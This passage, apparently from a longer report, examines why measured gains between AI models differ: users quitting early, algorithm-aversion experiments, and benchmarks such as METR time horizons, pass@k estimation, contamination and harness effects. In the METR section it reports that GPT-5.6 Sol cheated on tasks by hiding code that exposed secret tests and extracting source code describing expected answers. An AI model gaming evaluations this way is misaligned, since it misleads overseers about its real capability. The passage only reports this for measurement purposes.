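All of these results depend on assumptions about how people behave, and those assumptions may be wrong. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments in which the payoffs changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, contrary to the hot stove effect. Language models also change over time, so users who expect this may go back to them more often than the theory assumes.

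### When trying starts to pay

So far, users have only been estimating success rates, but they care whether using the model is worth the trouble. Judging it that way can hide a large improvement or make a smaller one look sudden.

Suppose an attempt takes 15 minutes, including checking the answer, and a success saves 120 minutes. If the success rate is p, an attempt saves 120p − 15 minutes on average. This is positive only when p is above 15 ÷ 120 = 12.5%, which we can call the threshold of usefulness.

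If the success rate rises from 2% to 8%, the model succeeds four times as often, but the average attempt still wastes 5.4 minutes, down from 12.6. A sensible user uses neither version and has no reason to notice the difference. When the rate then rises from 8% to 20%, the model succeeds only two and a half times as often, but an attempt now saves nine minutes on average, so to the user the model seems to have suddenly started working.

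Our baseline model, at 5%, is below the threshold, so the people who gave up on it were right to do so. Quitting the newer model after three failures can also be reasonable. The user who starts at even odds between 5% and 20% has an expected success rate of 12.5%, which is the threshold, so her first attempt breaks even on average. After three failures, her expected rate is 10.6%, and the value of another attempt is mostly in what she would learn for later problems. If the rate really is 20% and she would have had 200 suitable problems over the next year, she loses about 30 hours by quitting.

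The threshold varies between people. For the statistician with forty open questions, it is one in three (one hour of checking against three hours of work), which falls between the success rates of her two models. If success rates doubled every year from a start of 2%, the model would become useful to a user with a threshold of 5% after about 1.3 years, and to a user with a threshold of 25% after 3.6 years.

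If Lean checks the proofs and a person spends only two minutes on each attempt, the threshold falls from 12.5% to 1.7%. The rise in success rate from 2% to 8% is then very noticeable, because the average saving per attempt goes from less than half a minute to almost eight minutes. This may be part of what Wentworth and Lorell noticed in 2026.

Quitting early does more harm when results improve with practice. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compared options that start well and get worse with options of equal expected value that start badly and improve with practice. They found that even a rational learner who plans ahead comes to prefer the options that start well. If prompting is a skill that takes a few weeks to learn, a researcher's first attempts understate what the model could do for her later, yet she uses those attempts to decide whether to continue.

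### Distortions in the other direction

People who write about their experience with models have usually used them for a long time. In our example, these are the users who had at least one success in their first three attempts. Their average success rate over 20 attempts is 9.5% with the baseline model and 23.1% with the newer one. Both rates are too high because they include the lucky start that kept these users going. Luck played a larger part for users of the baseline model, so its rate is inflated more, and the newer model appears to be only 2.4 times as good.

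People also stop because they have succeeded. A mathematician who wants a proof of a lemma stops using the model once she has one. Shin and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which a user keeps going until the first success and then stops. If it comes on the fourth attempt, she records a success rate of 25%. With a true rate of p, the average recorded rate is p × ln(1/p) ÷ (1 − p). This gives 16% for the baseline model and 40% for the newer one, at least twice the true rate in each case.

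People are also more likely to publicize successes than failures. Suppose 100 people each make 20 attempts with the baseline model and nobody quits. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them will succeed four or more times, a rate of at least 20%. If only that person posts about it, readers will think the baseline model performs as well as the newer one does. Nie and colleagues note that geneticists call this problem the winner's curse, and that it comes from selective reporting, not from how people collect the data. It can therefore affect results even when everyone makes the same number of attempts.

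Bad publicity can last longer than good publicity. Denrell describes how this happens with online reviews. People avoid a product with poor reviews, and since only buyers write reviews, few people are left to correct an undeserved poor rating. A model that disappoints its first users in some field could keep a bad reputation there for the same reason.

Finally, users learn which problems to bring to a model. If the newer model succeeds on 5% of one kind of problem and 35% of another, a researcher with equal numbers of each can raise her success rate from 20% to 35% by bringing only the second kind. Conversely, if she gives a better model harder problems, her success rate may stay the same, and she may conclude that it is no better.

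With the true rates back at 5% and 20% for everyone, the answer depends on who is asked:

| Whose results | Baseline model | Newer model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user, quitting after three failures | 0% | 0% | none |
| Average of all users, quitting after three failures | 1.4% | 11.3% | 8.3 times |
| Average of the users who carried on to 20 attempts | 9.5% | 23.1% | 2.4 times |
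| Average of users who keep trying until they succeed | 16% | 40% | 2.6 times |
| All attempts pooled | 5% | 20% | 4 times |

Surveying more people doesn't help if they are the same sort of people. A survey of 10,000 persistent users would give a precise estimate of 23.1%, while one of 10,000 people chosen at random from everyone who had ever tried the model would give a precise median of zero.

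## Experiments on how people react to a model's errors and style

The previous section assumed that everyone quits after three failures. Psychologists have tested how people respond when a machine gets something wrong. Most of their experiments use statistical forecasting formulas, which psychologists call algorithms, but more recent studies use language models.

### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

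*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how business students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

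The model's forecasts were slightly better than the participants' own, off by about 23 percentiles on average compared with 27. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, and they rated their confidence in it lower, at about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

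The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so pride can't be the whole explanation. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. In one of the four experiments that made this comparison, though, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

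The largest experiment had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen its forecasts, and 55% chose it if they had. This drop is much milder than quitting after three failures. The drop across all participants may have been larger, because this comparison leaves out people who had lost faith in the model completely.

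Part of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the largest experiment, the model ranked six of the 50 states exactly right. Participants who had seen none of its forecasts expected 30, and those who had seen them expected about 15. A researcher who expects a language model to produce a finished proof on the first try may be disappointed in the same way.

Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is true of a fixed formula, but someone who believes it about language models in general has little reason to try the next model.

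### Being able to adjust the answer

People are more forgiving of a model's errors when they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast school students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

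Even a little control over the forecasts made people more likely to choose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by only two. In a final experiment, participants used the model for a first round of forecasts and then saw how well they had done. Dietvorst and colleagues report that being able to adjust the forecasts kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made errors, and made them more willing to keep using it.

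Language models usually give users far more control than this. A user can edit the answer, question a step or change the notes and try again, as Demski did. Users may therefore give up on a language model less readily than on a fixed formula. But a slightly inaccurate forecast is still useful, whereas one false step may make a proof worthless, and fixing the proof may take as long as writing a new one.

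### Trusting the machine more

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. The estimate was the average of many people's guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully tell one group that it came from other people and another group that it came from an algorithm.

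Logg and her colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and changes to 152 has moved nine of the 20 pounds, or 45%. People moved 45% of the way on average when they were told the advice came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. They also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). The researchers also asked 119 other researchers, recruited mostly through a society for the study of decision making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, this group expected people to trust the algorithm less.

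These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because the participants never found out how accurate the advice was. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people start out trusting an algorithm and lose some of that trust when they see its errors. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

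The preference for the algorithm weakened in two cases relevant to researchers: when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, and when the participants were professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### What people conclude from one answer

A researcher who gives up on a language model usually hasn't tried it on most of her problems, so she has to guess from a few answers how it would do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this guess. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The study collected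 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, people can't judge whether a model can do arithmetic from its correct answer about a television comedy. So the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when this would happen. For random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

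These percentages are BERT's predictions, though the survey answers showed the same pattern. The percentages measure only how often people revise their estimates, not by how much. Still, they suggest a failure is more likely than a success to change what people expect on other questions.

Vafa and colleagues suggest a reason, though they stress that it doesn't hold in every case. When a model gets an easy question about colours wrong, people conclude that it would also fail a hard question about chemistry, but they learn little about the hard question from a correct answer to the easy one. This reasoning works for people, who can rarely answer the hard question if they can't answer the easy one, but it can fail for language models, because different things are difficult for them. Llama-2 70B, a model released by Meta in 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity and then got a basic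 arithmetic question wrong. Similarly, a researcher may stop asking a model for help after it makes a mistake in simple algebra, even though it might still find the theorem she needs.

The study's main finding concerns overconfidence. The researchers used BERT to predict people's expectations of eight models, then compared how well those expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 did best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, but worst for a user who wants to be 99% sure, because people expected it to succeed on questions that it got wrong. But the differences at 99% were small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

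A user's overconfidence in a model can make a better model look worse. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out the first model's limits and gives it ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She then assumes that the second model can do all three kinds of mathematics and gives it ten questions of each, and it gets 20 out of 30 right. The second model solved twice as many questions, but the success rate she sees fell from 100% to 67%.

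### Do people come back for a new model?

None of these experiments shows whether people who give up on a model come back when a better one appears. Each forecasting experiment took place in a single session with a single model, and Vafa and his colleagues never asked anyone to decide whether to keep using a model.

What users know about progress depends heavily on how many of those who quit later try a newer model. In the previous section's example, 86% of people quit the baseline model after three failures. If one in five of them tries the newer model, along with everyone who didn't quit, about 15% of the original users will see it succeed within three attempts. If four in five try it, about 40% will.

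A company's usage logs could supply this number. For each person who had stopped using a model, the logs would show whether they returned in the weeks after a release. The company would also need to know how many people return in weeks without a release, since some come back for other reasons. But logs don't usually show whether an answer was correct, so they can't separate people who left because the model failed from people who had finished their work. Someone who switched to a competitor's model would also look like someone who had given up.

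### Preferring an older model's replies

In the earlier debate about personality, Ruthenis worried that a pleasant manner makes a model seem smarter. People can also underrate a more capable model because of its manner.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional scriptwriters to write conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. They had several language models write the next reply at each point in the conversation. Five people compared each model's reply with the scriptwriter's, without being told where either came from. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue.

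GPT-4o received lower ratings than GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4. This surprised the researchers, since GPT-4o does better on most benchmarks. They looked at 60 randomly chosen replies on which the two models' ratings differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging, which they think could explain its lower ratings.

Raters in Subasic and colleagues' study mostly judged how close each reply was to what a scriptwriter had written. They never said which reply they liked better, although Subasic and colleagues describe the result as people preferring GPT-3.5's output. Under the scoring instructions, a reply that contained everything in the scriptwriter's version but was longer could score at most 3 out of 5 for content, and raters could mark a reply as unreasonable for giving too much information. GPT-4o may therefore have lost points partly because of the scoring rules.

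GPT-5 scored higher than both, so newer models didn't always do worse. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, further on some of the scriptwriters' conversations. Its content and style scores rose by about 40%, to roughly the same level as GPT-5's. A few hundred conversations about phones and recipes are very unlikely to make a model as good as GPT-5 at research mathematics, so a model can improve a great deal on this kind of rating without getting any better at research.

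The study didn't test whether the replies were correct, and the researchers avoided complex mathematics and coding, so it doesn't measure how often people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The 2015 forecasting experiments come closer to measuring this. Many participants bet on their own forecasts even after seeing that the model's were more accurate, which on average cost them money.

### Are researchers any different?

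The participants in these studies were mostly students and people doing paid online tasks, and few were experts in what they were judging. The limited evidence suggests that experts rely on algorithms less. Besides the professional forecasters, Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject used a forecasting formula less and did worse as a result.

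People's confidence in their own judgment may be part of the reason. In one of the 2015 experiments, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within five. This easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts, and they chose the model less often, although they were no less confident in the model. Researchers in their own speciality are also likely to be confident in their judgment.

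In the forecasting experiments, the model made better forecasts than the people who rejected it, so rejecting it was a mistake. But GPT-4 was usually worse than a specialist at the specialist's own open problems, so a researcher who stopped using it for those may have been right.

Errors are also much harder to find in a mathematical proof than in the forecasting experiments. Participants in those experiments learned the true result straight after each forecast, while a mathematician may spend an afternoon looking for a false step. Losing that time could make her give up after fewer failures than the participants did, but she may also miss some errors and trust the model for longer than she should.

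## Old and new models tested on the same problems

Testers can remove the effect of users giving up early by deciding in advance to give each model the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same scoring, and to continue testing however badly a model starts. If the true success rates are 5% and 20%, and each model makes one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, we should expect about 50 and 200 successes. A model that fails its first three problems still attempts the other 997, so those three failures alone can't give it a recorded rate of zero.

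When both models are tested on the same problems, the newer one can't look worse just because people brought it harder questions. Suppose that out of 100 problems, both models solve 4, only the newer model solves 16, only the baseline model solves 1, and neither solves the other 79. The 16 to 1 split is the evidence that the newer model is better. If each model had its own 100 problems, the newer model could have solved more because its problems were easier.

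The price is that somebody needs a way to score the answers, so these tests mostly use problems that somebody has already solved.

### Business cases, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A case is a long description of an organisation facing a decision. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker when it first sells shares to the public. Another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Like research problems, these questions need a lot of context and judgment, but the case supplies the context and an instructor has already written a solution.

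Each model read the whole case and wrote one answer, without tools or follow-up questions. Patel and colleagues had turned each instructor's solution into a checklist averaging about 14 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, marked every answer item by item. With partial credit, the score for a question is the share of items the answer satisfies. Under the stricter rule, an answer counts only if it satisfies every item.

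| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

The margins of error are about two percentage points for partial credit and three or four for complete answers. The overall gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the last increase in complete answers, from 46.5% to 47.6%, could easily be due to chance.

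### How the scoring rule changes the gain

The size of the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 depends on how the same answers are scored. With partial credit, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 times as high as GPT-4 Turbo, but it gave 3.6 times as many complete answers. The share of checklist credit that the models missed fell by almost two-thirds, from 36.1% to 12.8%.

An all-or-nothing rule magnifies small improvements because an answer counts only if every item is right. Suppose a checklist has ten items and a model satisfies each one independently. If its chance on each item is 64%, it will give a complete answer 1.2% of the time (0.64¹⁰). At 87% per item, it will do so 25% of the time, or about 22 times as often. The real increase was much smaller because the misses weren't spread evenly across questions, and GPT-4 Turbo answered some completely while leaving out a lot on others.

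The scoring rule also affects when the progress seems to have happened. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score rose by 4.2 points with partial credit but by 14.1 points when only complete answers counted. The rule also changes which questions seem to have improved most. Numerical questions gained more than the others with partial credit (29.0 points against 20.8), but less when only complete answers counted (30.4 against 36.2).

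Complete answers matter more to someone who wants a proof, but partial credit better reflects the needs of someone who wants a list of possible explanations for a strange result, because a list with a few gaps is still useful.

Neither rule penalises false statements that fall outside the checklist. A model could therefore gain points by including more material in its answers, even if some of it is wrong. To check the automatic marking, three people with experience of grading business cases each marked the same ten answers. The automatic scores were 6.4 points higher than theirs on average and correlated only moderately with them (0.54). But the graders also disagreed with each other, and on one answer their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

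Patel and colleagues later added Claude Fable 5, which scored 88.0% with partial credit, no better than the 88.4% of the earlier and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that Anthropic had concentrated on software engineering. The partial-credit score may also have little room left to rise. Either way, this test doesn't show the jump that the person who kept asking for an isochrone map saw with Fable.

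### Searching for a new particle

*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on a task closer to a physicist's daily work. The models received about 122,000 simulated particle collisions, 772 of which involved an invented particle, and a second sample in which none did. They had to decide whether there was a new particle, estimate its mass and how common it was, and score each collision by how likely it was to involve the particle.

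Every model worked in the same harness, which ran several copies of the model in different roles. One copy directed the analysis, another wrote code, and two more reviewed the code and the reasoning. Each model had 16 runs.

The researchers judged the scores by how much they would make the new particle stand out. If a cut-off keeps a share s of the collisions that involve the particle and a share b of the other collisions, the improvement is s ÷ √b. Keeping everything gives 1, which is no improvement. Keeping half of the particle's collisions and only 1% of the others gives 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The table shows the improvement at the best cut-off for each run.

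| Model | Finished runs (of 16) | Average improvement | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1.28 | $0.87 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1.78 | $0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 3.36 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 4.46 | $1.21 |

The averages leave out unfinished runs, which makes GPT-4o look better. If we count each of its 11 unfinished runs as no improvement, its average falls from 1.28 to 1.09. If unfinished runs cost as much as finished ones, GPT-4o cost about $2.80 per finished analysis, counting the unfinished runs, which is more than twice as much as GPT-5.

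GPT-4o most often failed by writing a badly formatted file of scores, which happened in nine runs. That error has little to do with physics, and a harness that checked the file and sent back an error message might have rescued some of those runs. The results would probably still have been poor, since the runs GPT-4o finished barely improved on doing nothing.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did about equally well in most runs, and a few excellent runs account for most of the difference in their averages. Their methods differed more. GPT-5 always did what a physicist normally would and looked for a bump, a narrow range of masses with more collisions than expected. GPT-4.1 looked for one in only two runs and often concluded that there was no new particle.

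Diefenbacher and colleagues consider GPT-5's results comparable to those of human researchers, but they had made the task easier by supplying only the range of masses that contained the particle, along with a clean sample for comparison. GPT-4.1 did better when the prompt hinted that it would need machine learning, and better with dramatic prompts about the survival of humanity than with concise ones. In one run, they asked for an improvement of 20, and it passed 15, which is very good, but kept going until it ran out of steps and failed.

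### METR's time horizon

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are, so 60% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

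Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt them, and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are new to the project, so someone who already knew it would probably be faster. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.

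Each model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR (2026) published a revised set of 228 tasks in January and retested 14 models on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures below for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

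| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
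| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January figures for the more recent models are somewhat too high.

Using GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 as the baseline makes almost no difference on these tasks. The choice of tasks matters much more. GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's in the table, but on METR's previous set of tasks it was 26 times as long, at 138 minutes compared with 5.4 for GPT-4. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently.

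A horizon 61 times as long also doesn't mean 61 times as many solved problems. If b is 1 for both models, GPT-4 succeeds on 5.5% of one-hour tasks and GPT-5 on 78%, or 14 times as many. On one-minute tasks they succeed 78% and more than 99% of the time, so a user who only has short tasks would notice a much smaller improvement.

### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and it is running out of tasks that models fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure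 for Opus 4.6 literally either.

Another problem is cheating, which for METR (2026) includes exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its submissions that revealed what the secret tests checked, and in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

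METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust.

This uncertainty matters a great deal for comparing Sol with Mythos Preview but much less for comparing Sol with GPT-4, because even 11.3 hours is more than 190 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

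### Joining tests that the models didn't share

Most tests saturate too soon to cover the whole period since GPT-4. Researchers replace them with tests on which GPT-4 would have scored almost nothing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the replacements aren't comparable to scores on the originals.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models that took different tests in its Capabilities Index, which links the tests through models that took more than one. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy test and a middle model scores 80%. On a harder test, the middle model scores 20% and a new one scores 80%. Each step, from old to middle and from middle to new, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. If scores on both tests depend in the same way on a single underlying ability, the new model's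 odds on the easy test, which it never took, should be 64:1, or about 98%. Epoch fits a more flexible version of this relationship to scores from many models and tests at once.

Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can compare differences but can't say that GPT-6 Astra is a third better than GPT-4. A single score can also hide uneven progress. If models have improved much more at programming than at inventing definitions, an index built mostly from programming and mathematics tests will overstate the gain for someone like Wentworth.

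### Several attempts at the same problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an older model solves a problem on 5% of attempts and a newer model on 20%, the newer model is four times as likely to succeed with one attempt. With ten attempts, the chances rise to 40% and 89%, so the newer model is only 2.2 times as likely to succeed. With 50 attempts, they are 92% and almost 100%, and the gain nearly disappears. Two testers can therefore disagree about the size of a gain just because one allowed more attempts.

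In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Take a tester who makes 20 attempts with the baseline model, calculates the success rate and puts it into the formula for ten attempts. If she did this many times, her answers would average about 34% instead of 40%, because an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. OpenAI researchers avoided this in a 2021 test of models that write code. For n attempts with c successes, they used

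1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in 20 attempts, half of all groups of ten include it, so the estimate is 50%. The estimates average exactly 40% over many repetitions. The method needs at least as many attempts as k, so METR's six runs per task can't give an estimate for ten.

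It is also a mistake to apply the formula to an average over many problems. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore about 50%, and the formula would predict at least one success in ten attempts on 99.9% of tasks. If the tasks it always failed are truly beyond it, the real figure can't be much above two-thirds. (Some may not be, since a model with a 10% chance of success would still fail six times in a row more than half the time.)

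A model's repeated attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. If it never learned a theorem that the proof depends on, or misreads a definition in the question, its next attempt will probably fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a baseline model with a 5% success rate always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others. Ten attempts per problem would then still solve only 5% of the problems, not the 40% expected if attempts were independent. Estimating the chance of success within ten attempts separately for each problem, and then averaging, avoids this error.

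### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A test's answers may appear in a model's training data. This can exaggerate the measured improvement between models, because newer models are usually trained on more recent text. In the particle experiment, GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and GPT-5's in September 2024, so a test published between those dates could have appeared only in GPT-5's. The collision data were from before that period and had been studied a lot, so the training data of all four models could have included descriptions of suitable methods.

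Patel and colleagues used cases that publishers sell under licence and found no copies in five large public collections of training text. They couldn't check private training data. Models scored 15 points higher on finance questions about real firms than on those about fictional ones, which hints that they had memorized facts about real companies. But from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, scores rose by almost the same amount on questions about fictional and real firms (23.0 and 23.4 points), so memorized facts probably don't explain the gain.

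Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question in ten. An old model that solves 50% of the questions will score 45%, and a new one that solves 95% will score 85.5%. The new model actually fails a tenth as often as the old one, but its measured failure rate is about a quarter of the old one's (14.5% compared with 55%). As models improve, errors in the test account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. When METR revised its tasks, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

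### Tasks that a computer can check

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can't learn much about real work from such contrived tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the narrower point that a test that needs mechanical scoring will favour clear-cut tasks. METR accepts much of this. It has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

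Companies can also train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers. We should therefore expect scores to rise faster on these tasks than on a theorist's vague question about which definition to use.

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. This fits what Wentworth and Demski reported about novel theory, but these results don't measure how much models have improved at such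 work, since GPT-4 might have done far worse on the philosophical arguments or only slightly worse.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents may do much worse on ordinary research work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, whereas METR had measured about 12 hours for a model released in February. The two horizons aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates. Its researchers may also have given the agents different work in October than in March. Even so, the estimated success rate doubled in seven months, so the shorter horizon doesn't mean that progress was slow.

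### Unequal harnesses

A comparison can also go wrong when the harness suits one model better than another. METR tested this by running five models on the same tasks in its old and new harnesses. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old harness and 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164 minutes. Sonnet's horizon was thus 13 times GPT-4o's in the old harness and 27 times in the new one. Some of this difference is chance, and only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old harness. When METR repeated the test with three models on a larger set of tasks, the harness made little difference.

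The software used to run a model on a test, called a harness, can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. Comparing an old model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

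Using one harness for every model doesn't fully solve this, because a harness built for recent models may handicap an old one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original measurements mostly used a common harness, with slight changes for o1. A tester can instead give each model the best harness available for it, but that takes much more work and measures the model and harness together. Running both models in both harnesses would give four results, which would show how much changing the model and changing the harness each contribute, and whether the newer model benefits more from the better harness.

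### The baseline can no longer be run

It is probably too late to run that experiment on the original GPT-4. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models whose horizons it had measured on its old tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It included the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by running the new tasks in the old harness before OpenAI retired the model.

Patel and colleagues chose OpenAI's models because they could still access all four, but OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4 Turbo too. While GPT-4o is still available, testers could run it against a new model on fresh problems and use older tests to estimate how much better GPT-4o was than GPT-4. This relies on the same assumption as Epoch's index, that the gap between two models on one kind of problem carries over to another.

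A tester can mark saved answers again with a stricter rule or a corrected answer key. But nobody can ask the original GPT-4 a new question, or find out how often it would have solved an old one in 50 attempts instead of six.

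## Tests on unsolved problems and whole research projects

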